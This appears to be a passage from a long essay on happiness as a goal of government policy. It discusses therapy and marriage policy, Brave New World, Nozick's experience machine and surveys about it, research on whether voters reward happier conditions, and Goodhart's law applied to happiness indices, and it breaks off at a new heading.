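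- **Participation.** People know what the policy is for and take part willingly.

They contrast two kinds of psychological training. The British government made some welfare payments conditional on attending positive psychology sessions. The sessions taught skills, but they were based on the assumption that a bad attitude kept claimants out of work, and claimants who needed the money could hardly refuse to attend. They therefore met only the first condition. Healthy Minds, a school programme that teaches pupils to manage their emotions, could meet all three if it were open to everyone instead of singling out difficult pupils. Pupils can't easily refuse either, but people generally accept more paternalism in education.

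These conditions are demanding. Fabian and Pykett admit that participation takes time and money, and that applying it to something as broad as the Treasury's rules for appraising policies would require large-scale public deliberation. Their conditions would also exclude many harmless nudges, including the pension default, from which workers learn nothing.

### Therapy and marriage

All of these views support voluntary therapy, but they differ on marriage. A happiness maximizer would at least consider promoting it, because finding a partner adds an estimated 0.28 points of life satisfaction and living without one accounts for much of the misery in Britain. The government could offer couples free relationship courses, give married people a tax break, or make them wait longer for a divorce.

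| View | Voluntary therapy | Relationship course | Tax break for marriage | Longer wait for divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize happiness | Yes, if cost-effective | Yes, if cost-effective | Yes, if cost-effective | Yes, if total happiness rises |
| Go by what people value | Yes | Yes, for couples who want it | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Wellbeing as a primary good | Yes, up to a decent level | Only to prevent serious distress | No | No |
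| Capacity, empowerment and participation | Yes, with real consent | Yes, if voluntary | No | No |

The views support therapy for different reasons, so they imply different ways of running it. A happiness maximizer would fund it as long as it produced more WELLBYs per pound than the alternatives, including for people who were already fairly happy. If wellbeing is a primary good, the seriously ill should come first. By Haybron and Tiberius's standard, a patient who is afraid of flying and wants to visit her daughter abroad should be able to count the flight as a success, whatever her anxiety score. Cognitive behavioural therapy fits Fabian and Pykett's conditions well, since it teaches skills and patients can stop when they like. But if a jobcentre stopped the benefits of claimants who refused therapy, the same sessions would fail the participation test.

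A happiness maximizer might well agree with the liberals about a tax break for marriage. The UK's Marriage Allowance is worth up to £252 a year to a couple. Suppose that one in every hundred couples receiving it would otherwise have stayed single, and that marrying adds 0.28 points to each partner's satisfaction. These assumptions are generous, since most couples are together before they marry and happier people are more likely to marry.

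100 couples × £252 = £25,200 a year
2 people × 0.28 points = 0.56 WELLBYs a year

That is about 22 WELLBYs per £1 million, compared with roughly 530 for therapy, so a happiness maximizer would spend the money on therapists. A liberal would reject the tax break even if it worked, because many people live well without marrying and shouldn't have to pay extra tax for it. Haybron and Tiberius's view falls in between. Many couples do value marriage, but the tax break would go equally to couples who marry for the money.

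Relationship courses are easier to defend, because only people who want help need to attend, but it is less clear that they work. Building Strong Families, an American trial with about 5,000 unmarried couples who had a baby or were expecting one, offered half of them free courses. Three years later, the couples offered courses were no more likely to be together or married than the rest.

The disagreement is sharpest over divorce. Couples in England have to wait 20 weeks after applying before they can ask the court to move the divorce forward. Extending the wait to a year would cost the government very little, so a happiness maximizer would think even a small rise in average satisfaction justified it. Some couples might reconcile and be grateful for the delay, and Haybron and Tiberius's standard could justify it for them. But the delay would also keep people married for longer when they had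 already made up their minds to leave. Mill might accept some delay to protect children, who can be harmed by their parents' decision, but not to make the parents happier.

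## Would contentment produced by drugs, illusion or persuasion count as success?

Most of the policies discussed so far would make people happier by improving something in their lives, such as their health or income. A government could also raise life satisfaction by drugging people, deceiving them or persuading them to expect less. If reported happiness is all that matters, these methods are as good as any others, provided they work.

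### A country where everyone is content

In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, a world government grows babies in bottles and prepares each one for its future job. Technicians give embryos bound for the tropics a horror of cold by pairing cold with painful X-rays. They starve embryos of the lowest caste of oxygen so that they never become intelligent enough to be bored. The director of the hatchery explains that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny". The adults have easy work, plenty of sex and entertainment, and a ration of a drug called soma to take when something still upsets them.

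Mustapha Mond, who rules western Europe in Huxley's *Brave New World*, says that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". Huxley makes him an honest defender of the system. Mond admits that *Othello* is better than the entertainments that replaced it, but he bans it, and he restricts scientific research because discoveries might unsettle people. He says the government once cut the working day in Ireland to four hours, and people only became restless and took more of the drug soma. When a visitor later complains that such pleasures degrade people, Mond replies that this is true only by "some other standard than ours".

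As an argument against a happiness target, the novel comes to this:

1. If a society succeeds to the extent that its members report being satisfied, Mond's society is a great success.
2. It is not a great success.
3. So a society's success depends on something besides reported satisfaction.

Mustapha Mond's subjects in Huxley's *Brave New World* would score highly on any happiness survey, especially since he exiles the discontented to remote islands. Advocates can reply that no real government could condition people so thoroughly, and that people who lose their freedom usually become less happy. Those are good reasons not to expect Huxley's world, but if conditioning is wrong only because it doesn't work, better techniques would make it acceptable.

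### Nozick's machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick asked whether you would plug in, and expected you to refuse.

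He gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality that other people haven't manufactured. He then imagined a machine that would give you whatever character you liked, and another that would produce any result you wanted in the world. He thought something would still be missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

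Nozick returned to the idea in 1989 with a more ordinary example. Few parents would want their child to have a happy life that depended on deceptions the child never discovered, with friends who sneered in private and an unfaithful partner.

Nozick's experience machine argument targets the view that how well a person's life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this includes theories based on other mental states as well as pleasure. The argument mostly doesn't affect the view that people's lives go well when they get what they want, because most people want real friends and the machine would give them only imaginary ones.

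Huxley's example is a problem for that view too. Mond's subjects really have the jobs and lovers they want, but the state conditioned them to want these. A government that never lied to anyone could therefore satisfy Nozick and still shape its citizens' desires as Mond does.

### The prison cell and the harmless drug

Layard and De Neve answer Nozick by reversing his question. They ask you to imagine that you are already having a lovely time in his experience machine and are offered solitary confinement in a real, rat-infested cell instead. They expect you to hesitate before choosing reality.

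This version changes two things at once, because you now start inside the machine and reality is horrible. You might stay because you are used to your life there or because you hate rats, and neither reason shows that reality has no value. A person who would lie to escape torture may still value honesty. Nozick also ruled out this comparison in 1989, writing that the question was not whether the machine was better than "extremely dire alternatives".

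Layard and De Neve have a stronger reply about drugs. People have always used alcohol and other substances to feel better, and the problem has been the side effects. They think it might be hard to object to a drug that improved everyone's mood without side effects.

It would be hard to object to an adult taking such a drug on a Friday evening. Even Nozick accepted that the machine's pleasures might be fine in limited doses. But soma is disturbing largely because the government hands it out to stop people from minding how they live. Bad feelings can be useful. If a drug kept factory workers cheerful whatever happened, they would be less likely to complain about a foreman who cheated them, and nobody else would learn of the problem from their survey answers. Layard and De Neve could count this as a side effect, but then a drug without side effects is much harder to imagine than they suggest.

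### What people choose

Philosophers have since tested whether people would refuse the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students, and 84% chose reality.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people who refuse are mostly attached to the life they already have. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), he asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation, and to decide whether to leave it. He told some nothing about their real life, others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

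Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated this with the main change that Boris would be equally happy either way.

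| Study | People asked | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | 79 | Enter it, as in Nozick's story | 16% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Stay, or leave for an undescribed life | 46% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Stay, or leave to be a rich artist | 50% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Stay, or leave for prison | 87% |
| Weijers | 77 | Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | 81 | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |

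De Brigard's results separate the effects of the two changes that Layard and De Neve made together. When students were told that they were already in the machine, but not what reality was like, 46% chose to stay. When they were told that they were really in prison, 87% did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only that 13% chose to leave and doesn't mention the prison, which makes status quo bias look much stronger than it was. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives all three results.

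The gap between 16% and 46% suggests that the starting point matters. However, De Brigard's groups were small, and he never gave his students Nozick's version. In 2011 Weijers found that 60% chose the machine for Boris if he had already spent half his life there, compared with 48% if he hadn't, but when Weijers repeated the comparison in 2012, the difference was too small to tell from chance. Asking about a stranger and removing distractions from the story probably did more than the starting point to raise the share choosing the machine from 16% to 55%.

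People may also refuse the machine because they would lose their family and friends. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked Americans online whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said yes. When he told another group that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own, 68% said yes. Attachment to real people is hardly a bias, since it is part of the contact with reality that Nozick thought people wanted. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that people may simply dislike risk, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning. But those users know the world is virtual, and the people they meet in it are real.

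Many answers are unreliable for the simpler reason that people ignore the terms of the story. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine did this, for example by worrying that it might break down. Philosophers seem to do no better. Guido Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), tested whether their training prevents such mistakes. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others misread the story or added to it.

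Rowland's version gives the clearest evidence that people value reality, because the two lives differ in little else. It has a weakness that *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018) calls the "freebie problem". Boris gives up nothing by living in reality, so anyone who suspects that reality might matter slightly will choose it for him. Rowland also didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference.

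Most people therefore seem to give reality some value, but would trade it for a large enough gain in happiness. This doesn't prove them right, but a government that counts only happiness gives reality no value in itself, and few people seem to agree with that.

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences. Only 29% of people would enter the machine, but 53% would take the pill. The pill would leave them in the real world with their real friends, so it instead tests whether people want their feelings to suit their circumstances. It is also closer to what a government could offer, and the narrow majority in favor gives Layard and De Neve some support.

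### Is life satisfaction harder to fake than pleasure?

The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In another version of his life, they are all deceiving him for their own gain, but he never finds out and feels exactly the same. If pleasure is all that matters, both lives are equally good.

An advocate of life satisfaction could go further and count only informed answers. When the businessman rates his life at 9, he is judging his marriage and career, and in the second version he has his facts wrong. If he knew the truth, he might answer 2. Frijters and colleagues use the life satisfaction question out of respect for citizens' own views, and deceiving citizens isn't respectful.

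But a survey records the answer people give now, which is 9 in both cases. Life satisfaction is a better measure than pleasure in cases of deception only if the government adjusts people's answers for what they don't know.

Life satisfaction may even be easier than day-to-day mood to manipulate by lowering aspirations. A government needs something like soma to make a tired and anxious worker feel better during the day, but it may only need to convince him that nobody can expect more to raise his rating of his life.

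### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

The philosopher L. W. Sumner addressed both problems in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He thinks a person's life goes well when she is happy with it, provided her happiness is informed and autonomous. Her happiness is informed if it doesn't depend on ignorance of facts that would change her own assessment. It is autonomous if she judges her life by standards that are her own, not instilled through manipulation or indoctrination.

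The businessman fails the first condition, unless he is unusual and wouldn't mind the deception, and Mond's subjects fail the second. Sumner doesn't ask officials to judge whether people value the right things, so his approach leaves room for disagreement about how to live. He would accept what people report about their lives unless there is a particular reason to doubt it.

To respect the first condition, a government would have to find out how far people's ratings depend on what they don't know. Suppose a factory has been polluting a town's air. Researchers could tell a random half of the residents about the pollution, then ask everyone how satisfied they are with their lives. If the residents who were told averaged 6.8 and the others 7.4, up to 0.6 points of the town's satisfaction would depend on ignorance. Part of the difference might be temporary shock, so the researchers would need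 to ask again months later. The researchers would also have to know about the pollution themselves, which would be difficult if the government were hiding it.

Autonomy is harder to measure. A survey could ask whether people still accept their standards after learning how they came to hold them. Researchers could also check whether people can read banned ideas, criticize the government in public, meet people who live differently and leave the country. These checks concern institutions as much as feelings, and nobody knows how many WELLBYs a free press should count for. A government could more sensibly require that these checks be met before it trusts the ratings.

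Mond replies that everyone "goes through life inside a bottle", and he is right that parents and teachers shape what people want in every society. But only some upbringings equip people to question how they were raised. A girl whose parents raise her to be a farmer can read about other lives and change her mind, while Mond bans *Othello* to stop people from doing the same.

### Treatment, propaganda and silence

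Sumner's conditions help to separate policies that could have the same effect on a survey.

*The Experience Machine And Psychiatric Drugs*, by Asplund and Gustavsson, compares psychiatric drugs with Nozick's machine. Treating depression can resemble giving people a mild version of soma, but it can also correct their judgement, which depression often distorts. If depression has convinced a woman that her friends despise her, and treatment helps her see that they don't, she becomes better informed as well as happier. She also knows what she is taking and can normally stop. The case would be different if a doctor sedated her without telling her, or if a landlord paid for her pills so that she would put up with a freezing flat.

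Propaganda that lowers aspirations fails the second condition, and often the first. Poverty can lower people's hopes without anyone intending it, but officials who use propaganda this way do so on purpose. Such propaganda could also be extremely cheap. A hypothetical £1 million campaign might persuade a million adults that people abroad live no better than they do, and raise their life satisfaction by 0.01 points for a year.

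1,000,000 people × 0.01 points = 10,000 WELLBYs

That is about nineteen times what therapy was expected to produce for the same money. An official who ranked policies only by WELLBYs per pound would fund the campaign first. Advocates could object that people would lose trust in the government if they found out about the campaign, but that risk would only give the official a reason to hide it better.

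Lowering aspirations isn't always wrong, however. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião also lowered people's hopes of what a raise would do for them, but they did so by showing them evidence, which they were free to reject.

Withholding bad news doesn't change what people want, so it fails only the first condition. If ministers hide a report that a pension fund is running out of money, future pensioners will stay satisfied for a while. But they still want a secure old age, and they lose the chance to save more or vote the ministers out. A happiness maximizer would usually oppose this too, because the truth will make people more miserable if it comes out when they are too old to save.

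The two views lead to different conclusions when the truth would never come out and nobody could act on it. Suppose an army tells parents that their son died instantly, when he actually suffered for hours. If only their happiness counts, the army should lie. By Sumner's standard, the right choice depends on the parents, because some would be grateful for the lie and others would want to know how their son died, however much it hurt.

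## Do voters reward governments when people are happier?

Economists and political scientists have found in many countries that governing parties get more votes when the economy is doing well, which gives ministers who want to be re-elected a strong reason to care about growth. If voters also reward governments for making people happier, ministers have a reason to pursue happiness even without an official target. The economist George Ward, one of Layard's co-authors, concludes in *Happiness and Voting Behavior* (2019) that governments do gain votes this way, beyond what they gain from a good economy.

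Voters can't see most of what a government does, but they know how their own lives are going. Ward (2015), in *Is Happiness a Predictor of Election Results?*, uses a standard economic model to explain why this might be enough. Good politicians always choose policies that make voters happy. Bad politicians would rather do something else, such as favour a friend's company, but may behave well to win a second term. Suppose half of politicians are good, and 40% of bad ones behave well in their first term. A voter who is happy can work out the chance that her government is a good one:

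0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71%

A newcomer would have only a 50% chance of being good, so the voter votes to keep the government. Bad politicians know this, so they will behave well if a second term is worth more to them than what they could gain by misbehaving now.

### Elections in Europe since the 1970s

Ward (2020), in *Happiness and Voting*, tested whether governing parties in Europe win more votes when people are more satisfied. The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys have asked people since 1973 whether they are very, fairly, not very or not at all satisfied with their lives. Ward compared the national average shortly before each election with the share of the vote that the governing parties went on to win. In outline, the model in his 2015 version was:

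governing parties' vote = β × life satisfaction + their previous vote + country effect + year effect + other controls

The country effect removes permanent differences, such as Danes being more satisfied than Italians, and the year effect removes anything that affected all the countries at once. The other controls include the number of parties in government.

*How Wellbeing Affects Voting*, a textbook chapter by Layard and De Neve, gives the main results from the 2020 article, which covers 139 elections in 15 countries between 1973 and 2014.

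| | Variation in the governing parties' vote explained | Extra votes from a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 9% | 6 percentage points |
| Economic growth | 7% | 3 percentage points |
| Unemployment | 4% | not given |

Life satisfaction predicts the vote slightly better than growth does, though either leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained. The last column makes satisfaction look twice as important, but this is probably misleading. In the 2015 version, which covers 134 elections, a standard deviation of life satisfaction is 0.31 points on the four-point scale. Most of that reflects differences between countries. Within Britain, the standard deviation was only 0.10 points, while growth varied nearly as much within Britain as across the whole sample. Using that version's estimates of 6.6 points for satisfaction and 3.5 for growth, typical changes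 in Britain would shift the vote by:

Life satisfaction: 6.6 × (0.10 ÷ 0.31) = 2.1 percentage points
Economic growth: 3.5 × (2.09 ÷ 2.65) = 2.8 percentage points

So happiness seems to matter about as much as growth, not twice as much.

Ward also checked in 2015 whether satisfaction in the year after an election was related to the result, which would suggest that something else explained the link between earlier satisfaction and the result. The estimate was about half as large as for the year before and not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but 134 elections are too few to rule out a link of that size.

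### American counties

Ward, De Neve and two colleagues studied the 2016 US presidential election using more than two million answers to Gallup's daily survey. Support for Donald Trump was 7 percentage points lower in counties where life satisfaction was one standard deviation higher, and 12 points lower where the satisfaction people expected in five years was one standard deviation higher. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ward calls unhappiness the best single predictor of which areas voted most strongly for Trump, ahead of income, education and race.

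A Democrat was president before both elections in that study, 2012 and 2016, so voters in unhappy counties may have been voting against the government or simply for Republicans. Chan, Solomon and Cheung (2022), in *Changes in Subjective Well-Being Predict Changes in U.S. … Election Outcomes*, provide a better test. They used answers from 3.2 million Americans, covered elections from 2010 to 2020, including Trump's defeat as the sitting president, and published their analysis plan in advance.

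When a county's average life satisfaction fell by one point out of ten, the party out of power gained an extra 0.49 percentage points in presidential elections and 0.84 in Senate elections. Across metropolitan areas, which have more respondents and so more reliable averages, the presidential figure was 1.48 points, but Senate elections showed no clear effect. A one-point fall is very large, since changes in metropolitan areas had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. A fall of that size would shift the presidential vote by about half a percentage point, enough to decide only a very close race.

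In elections to the House of Representatives, by contrast, people who were more satisfied with their lives were less likely to vote for the party in power. This may be because Chan and colleagues defined that party as the one with a House majority. Republicans held the majority for most of Barack Obama's presidency, so an unhappy voter who switched to them to punish Obama would have counted as supporting the party in power.

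### Brexit and populist parties

Unhappy people also seem more likely to vote against the political establishment. In the 2016 primaries, unhappier counties favoured Trump among Republicans and Bernie Sanders among Democrats. In a survey of 17,000 French voters in 2017, supporters of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen were the least satisfied with their lives. The difference was smaller in a study of about 180,000 adults in 29 European countries, where the most satisfied people were 3.7 percentage points less likely to have voted for a populist party than otherwise similar people who were the least satisfied.

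The evidence on Brexit is weaker. In one British survey, people dissatisfied with their lives were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to want to leave the European Union. Another analysis of the same survey found that feeling financially insecure mattered more.

Average life satisfaction in western Europe hardly changed while populist parties grew, so falling happiness doesn't easily explain their rise. Ward suggests that these parties may have become better at appealing to people who were already unhappy, or that worry, sadness and anger, which did increase, matter more than life satisfaction. If so, opposition politicians also have something to gain from keeping voters discontented.

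### British regions from 1996 to 2025

The second half of Cotofan's report for the World Wellbeing Movement covers voting in the 12 nations and regions of the UK. It uses two linked surveys that follow the same people over time and ask them to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. Cotofan counts ratings of 1 to 3 as below the Happiness Poverty Line and only a rating of 7 as flourishing.

The survey data give 353 region-years, one for each region in each year, of which 328 enter the analysis of support for the government. For voting and turnout, they give only 95 observations, from eight general elections in 11 regions and seven in Northern Ireland. The regression is:

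Yᵣₜ = β₀ + β₁WBᵣₜ + β₂Unempᵣₜ + β₃Incomeᵣₜ + Tₜ + Eᵣₜ

Y is the share of people in region r at time t who support the government, say they voted for it, or say they voted at all. WB is one of the three wellbeing measures, and the next two terms are unemployment and household income. T is a year effect, which removes the effects of whatever happened across the whole country that year, and E is the error. The table gives β₁, which is how many standard deviations Y changes when wellbeing rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant at the 5% level.

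| Outcome and wellbeing measure | Wellbeing alone | Adding unemployment and income | Adding year effects too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support: life satisfaction | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Support: below the line | −0.27 | −0.20 | −0.43 |
| Support: flourishing | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Vote for government: life satisfaction | 0.32 | 0.21* | 0.23* |
| Vote for government: below the line | −0.31 | −0.62 | −0.43* |
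| Vote for government: flourishing | −0.01* | 0.04* | 0.24* |
| Turnout: life satisfaction | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Turnout: below the line | 0.07* | 0.42* | −0.20* |
| Turnout: flourishing | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

The results for support are consistent. If a typical region varies about as much as the whole sample, the estimate of 0.41 implies that a 0.15-point rise in life satisfaction goes with about 6 percentage points more support for the government. The results for actual votes are much weaker, and none is significant at the 5% level once Cotofan includes year effects.

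She concludes that wellbeing is often at least as good a predictor as income and unemployment. The next table compares all three, using life satisfaction as the wellbeing measure.

| Outcome | Year effects | Life satisfaction | Unemployment | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | No | 0.29 | 0.09* | −0.14* |
| Support | Yes | 0.41 | 0.01* | 0.35* |
| Vote for government | No | 0.21* | −0.52 | 0.31 |
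| Vote for government | Yes | 0.23* | −0.01* | 0.13* |
| Turnout | No | 0.59 | −0.06* | 0.39 |
| Turnout | Yes | 0.55 | −0.18* | −0.08* |

Unemployment has more than twice as strong a link with votes for the government as life satisfaction does when year effects are left out, but the link with unemployment disappears when they are included. A recession usually hits every region at once, so year effects remove most of what voters might be reacting to. The estimates with year effects show only whether the government won more votes in regions that did better than others that year, so they can't show that voters care less about the economy than about their happiness.

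The 95 election results also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only eight elections, and one unusual election can affect the findings a lot. The 2024 election, when the Conservatives lost heavily while life satisfaction was still below its pre-pandemic level, supplies 12 of the 95. Cotofan also measures each region against its own average and spread, so a tiny change in Northern Ireland, where Labour doesn't run candidates, can count as much as a large swing elsewhere. Her description of wellbeing as "one of the clearest pathways to boosting the popularity of governments" goes well beyond this evidence.

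### Do happy people support the government, or do its supporters become happier?

People tend to be happier when the party they support is in power, as Gray, Pickard and Munford (2018) found in *Election Outcomes and Individual Well-being*, using British data that follow the same people over time. This could produce Cotofan's results even if happiness didn't affect anyone's vote. When Labour won in 1997, support for the government would have jumped in Labour areas such as the North East. If the victory also pleased Labour supporters, life satisfaction would have risen most there too. Year effects don't solve this problem, because a change of government affects regions differently.

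In 2015, Ward tried to account for partisanship by adjusting people's happiness ratings for how far their politics were from the government's. This weakened the link between happiness and votes by 29%, or by 8% when he also controlled for the economy, so partisanship probably explains part of the link but not all of it.

Happiness and votes might also share a cause. For example, if living costs rise by more than official figures show, people could become less satisfied and turn against the government as a result. The happiness data would then reflect economic changes that the official figures missed, and ministers would have no new reason to look beyond the economy.

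Liberini, Redoano and Proto (2017), in *Happy voters*, studied individuals instead of regions. They followed 4,882 people in Britain who said each year which party they would support if there were an election the next day. People were 1.6 percentage points more likely to support the prime minister's party when they were satisfied with their lives, meaning at least 5 out of 7. A 10% rise in family income added only 0.18 points. The effect of satisfaction was larger, at 2.4 points, among the 1,520 people who usually felt close to no party. If partisanship explained the result, one would expect a smaller effect in this group.

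### Voting after a bereavement

For stronger evidence of cause and effect, Liberini and colleagues looked at people whose husband or wife had died, which makes people much less happy but is rarely the government's fault. They matched 230 widowed people with 230 others who had seemed about equally likely to lose a spouse, and compared how support for the government changed in each group. Suppose support fell from 40% to 30% among the widowed and from 40% to 38% among the others. The estimated effect would be:

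(30 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −8 percentage points

The actual estimate, comparing the two years before the death with the two years after, was also about 8 points. The effect was clearest among women, whose satisfaction also fell more, and it faded as people's satisfaction recovered. People who had been their family's main earner reacted much like those who hadn't, so lost income doesn't seem to explain the effect.

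This is good evidence that personal unhappiness can reduce support for a government. But Liberini and colleagues calculate that a one-point fall in satisfaction after a bereavement goes with a 12% fall in support, while in their main analysis a one-point difference in satisfaction changed support by only about three quarters of a percentage point. A gap that large suggests that losing a spouse also affects political views in other ways. For example, a widow may have lost the person she talked to about politics, or had a bad experience with a hospital.

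Liberini and colleagues tested whether widowed people blamed the government for their spouse's death. If they did, those bereaved under the Conservatives should have stopped punishing the government once Labour took over. The researchers found no sign of this and concluded that voters can't separate what the government is responsible for from what it isn't. But with only 230 widowed people, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

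### Do football results change elections?

In 2010 Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that when a local college football team won in the ten days before an American election, the party in power gained about 1.6 percentage points of the vote in that county. They thought the win put people in a good mood, but they didn't measure happiness.

Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes argued in 2015 that the apparent effect of college football games on elections was probably due to chance. They found that it was stronger in counties with less interest in college football, and that professional football, which is more popular, had no effect. In *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), Malhotra, Mo and two colleagues added new elections to the old data. The effect became smaller but was still mostly in the expected direction.

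In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, Fowler and Montagnes reply that the combined data prove little because they still include the original result. When they looked only at the new elections, most of the estimates were in the opposite direction. Malhotra and his colleagues accept that the evidence is weaker than it first seemed, but prefer to use all the data. Fowler and Montagnes have the better argument, since new data are the best test of a surprising result. They also doubt similar findings about tornadoes, droughts and floods.

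The bereavement study doesn't depend on any of this, because it measured happiness and political support in the same people. But it is now much less certain that voters regularly punish governments for bad luck.

### How good is the incentive?

Luck makes happiness a worse guide to how well a government is doing. In Ward's model, a politician who behaves well always makes voters happy and one who behaves badly never does. If people's happiness instead depended on a coin toss half the time, it would tell voters less about how the politician had behaved.

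| | Chance that voters are happy if the politician behaves well | If the politician behaves badly | Gain from behaving well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No luck | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Luck decides half the time | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

Now behaving well improves a politician's chances of re-election only half as much, so more bad politicians will misbehave. Voters will also vote out a quarter of the good governments. Voters who could tell luck from policy would avoid both problems. Even so, half the incentive remains, because making people happy still improves a politician's chances.

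Voters' short memories may distort the incentive further. In the 2015 version of his study, Ward found that governments lost votes when satisfaction fell in the election year, but did not clearly gain votes when it rose. Changes since the previous election also made no clear difference once he accounted for the current level of satisfaction. A minister who wanted votes would therefore try hardest to prevent a fall in satisfaction just before an election, and would have less reason to start programmes that take years to work. Labour launched England's talking therapies programme in 2008 and lost power in 2010, well before the programme reached its recovery target.

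The most miserable people may have the least influence, because they seem less likely to vote. In an American survey of about 1,300 people, those who were very satisfied with their lives were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have voted than similar people who weren't. Other American research found that depressed people vote less. A Swiss study that followed the same people over time found no link between satisfaction and voting, so this may not be true everywhere. Where unhappy people do vote less, a party gains fewer votes by treating depression than by pleasing people who are already fairly content.

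Ministers therefore have some electoral reason to care about happiness, especially to stop it from falling. But the incentive is weaker than it looks from the headline figures, and it favours quick results over lasting ones.

### Winning votes and choosing the right goal

Even a strong link between happiness and votes wouldn't show that governments ought to maximize happiness. Voters also reward economic growth, and advocates of happiness policy don't accept that as a reason to maximize GDP. In Ward's model, voters use their happiness as a clue to how good the government is, and they can do this whatever they think government is for. A voter who believes the state's main job is to protect rights might still take her own contentment as a sign that ministers are competent.

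Voters can also reward policies that are wrong. A government that banned a minority's worship, as in the earlier example, might well win an election because the ban pleased the majority, but winning would not make the ban any more just.

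## What happens to a happiness index once governments are judged by it?

A voter knows how her own life is going but not how the rest of the country feels. If a government promised to raise a national happiness index, such as average life satisfaction, she could judge the government by the published figure. Ministers would then have a reason to raise that figure whether or not anybody became happier.

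### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that the idea looked promising in Britain because early research had found quite a stable relationship between money, output and prices. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that such relationships then broke down, and that those involving the measures chosen as targets broke down worst. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway joke. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later.

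Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real patterns, not coincidences, and that these patterns depend on the institutions of their time. This makes the law relevant to happiness, because life satisfaction ratings do carry information about people's lives, but researchers mostly established this when nobody stood to gain from a high or low score.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the 1970s, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). He thought that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This second claim, that the processes themselves suffer, goes further than Goodhart's law. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in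 Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, which paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores became useless, and the pupils lost time they could have spent learning.

### Noise, broken links and gaming

An index can mislead even if everyone is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a measure M as the true goal G plus random error:

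M = G + error

Suppose a government rewards the towns with the highest average life satisfaction, and surveys 400 people in each. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the error in a town's average has a standard deviation of 2 ÷ √400, or 0.1 points. If the towns' true averages also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected share of a town's lead that is real is:

0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.1²) = 50%

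A town that scores 0.3 points above average probably has a true happiness level only about 0.15 points above average. Its score will tend to fall next year, and ministers may wrongly conclude that its officials have become complacent.

Some Chinese officials are already judged by public satisfaction scores. In *花式“讨好评”，难获“真满意”* (Jiang and Zhou, 2023), an article in the Chinese current affairs magazine *Banyuetan*, a local official complained that two places might score 96.1% and 96.3% and end up far apart in the rankings. If interviewers reached 1,000 people in each place, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.6 points about half the time.

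A government can also break the link between a measure and its goal by acting on the measure directly. Suppose happy people tend to speak well of their lives, so a ministry launches a campaign to get everyone to do so. Unhappy people may start politely answering 8 out of 10, even though the ministry meant to cheer them up. The link can also break at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Life satisfaction scales have a similar limit, because someone who already answers 10 can't report any improvement.

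Gaming is different because somebody exploits the measure for their own ends. A larger survey reduces noise, and an audit may catch cheating, but neither would repair the damage done by the ministry's well-meant campaign.

### Would citizens lie about their happiness?

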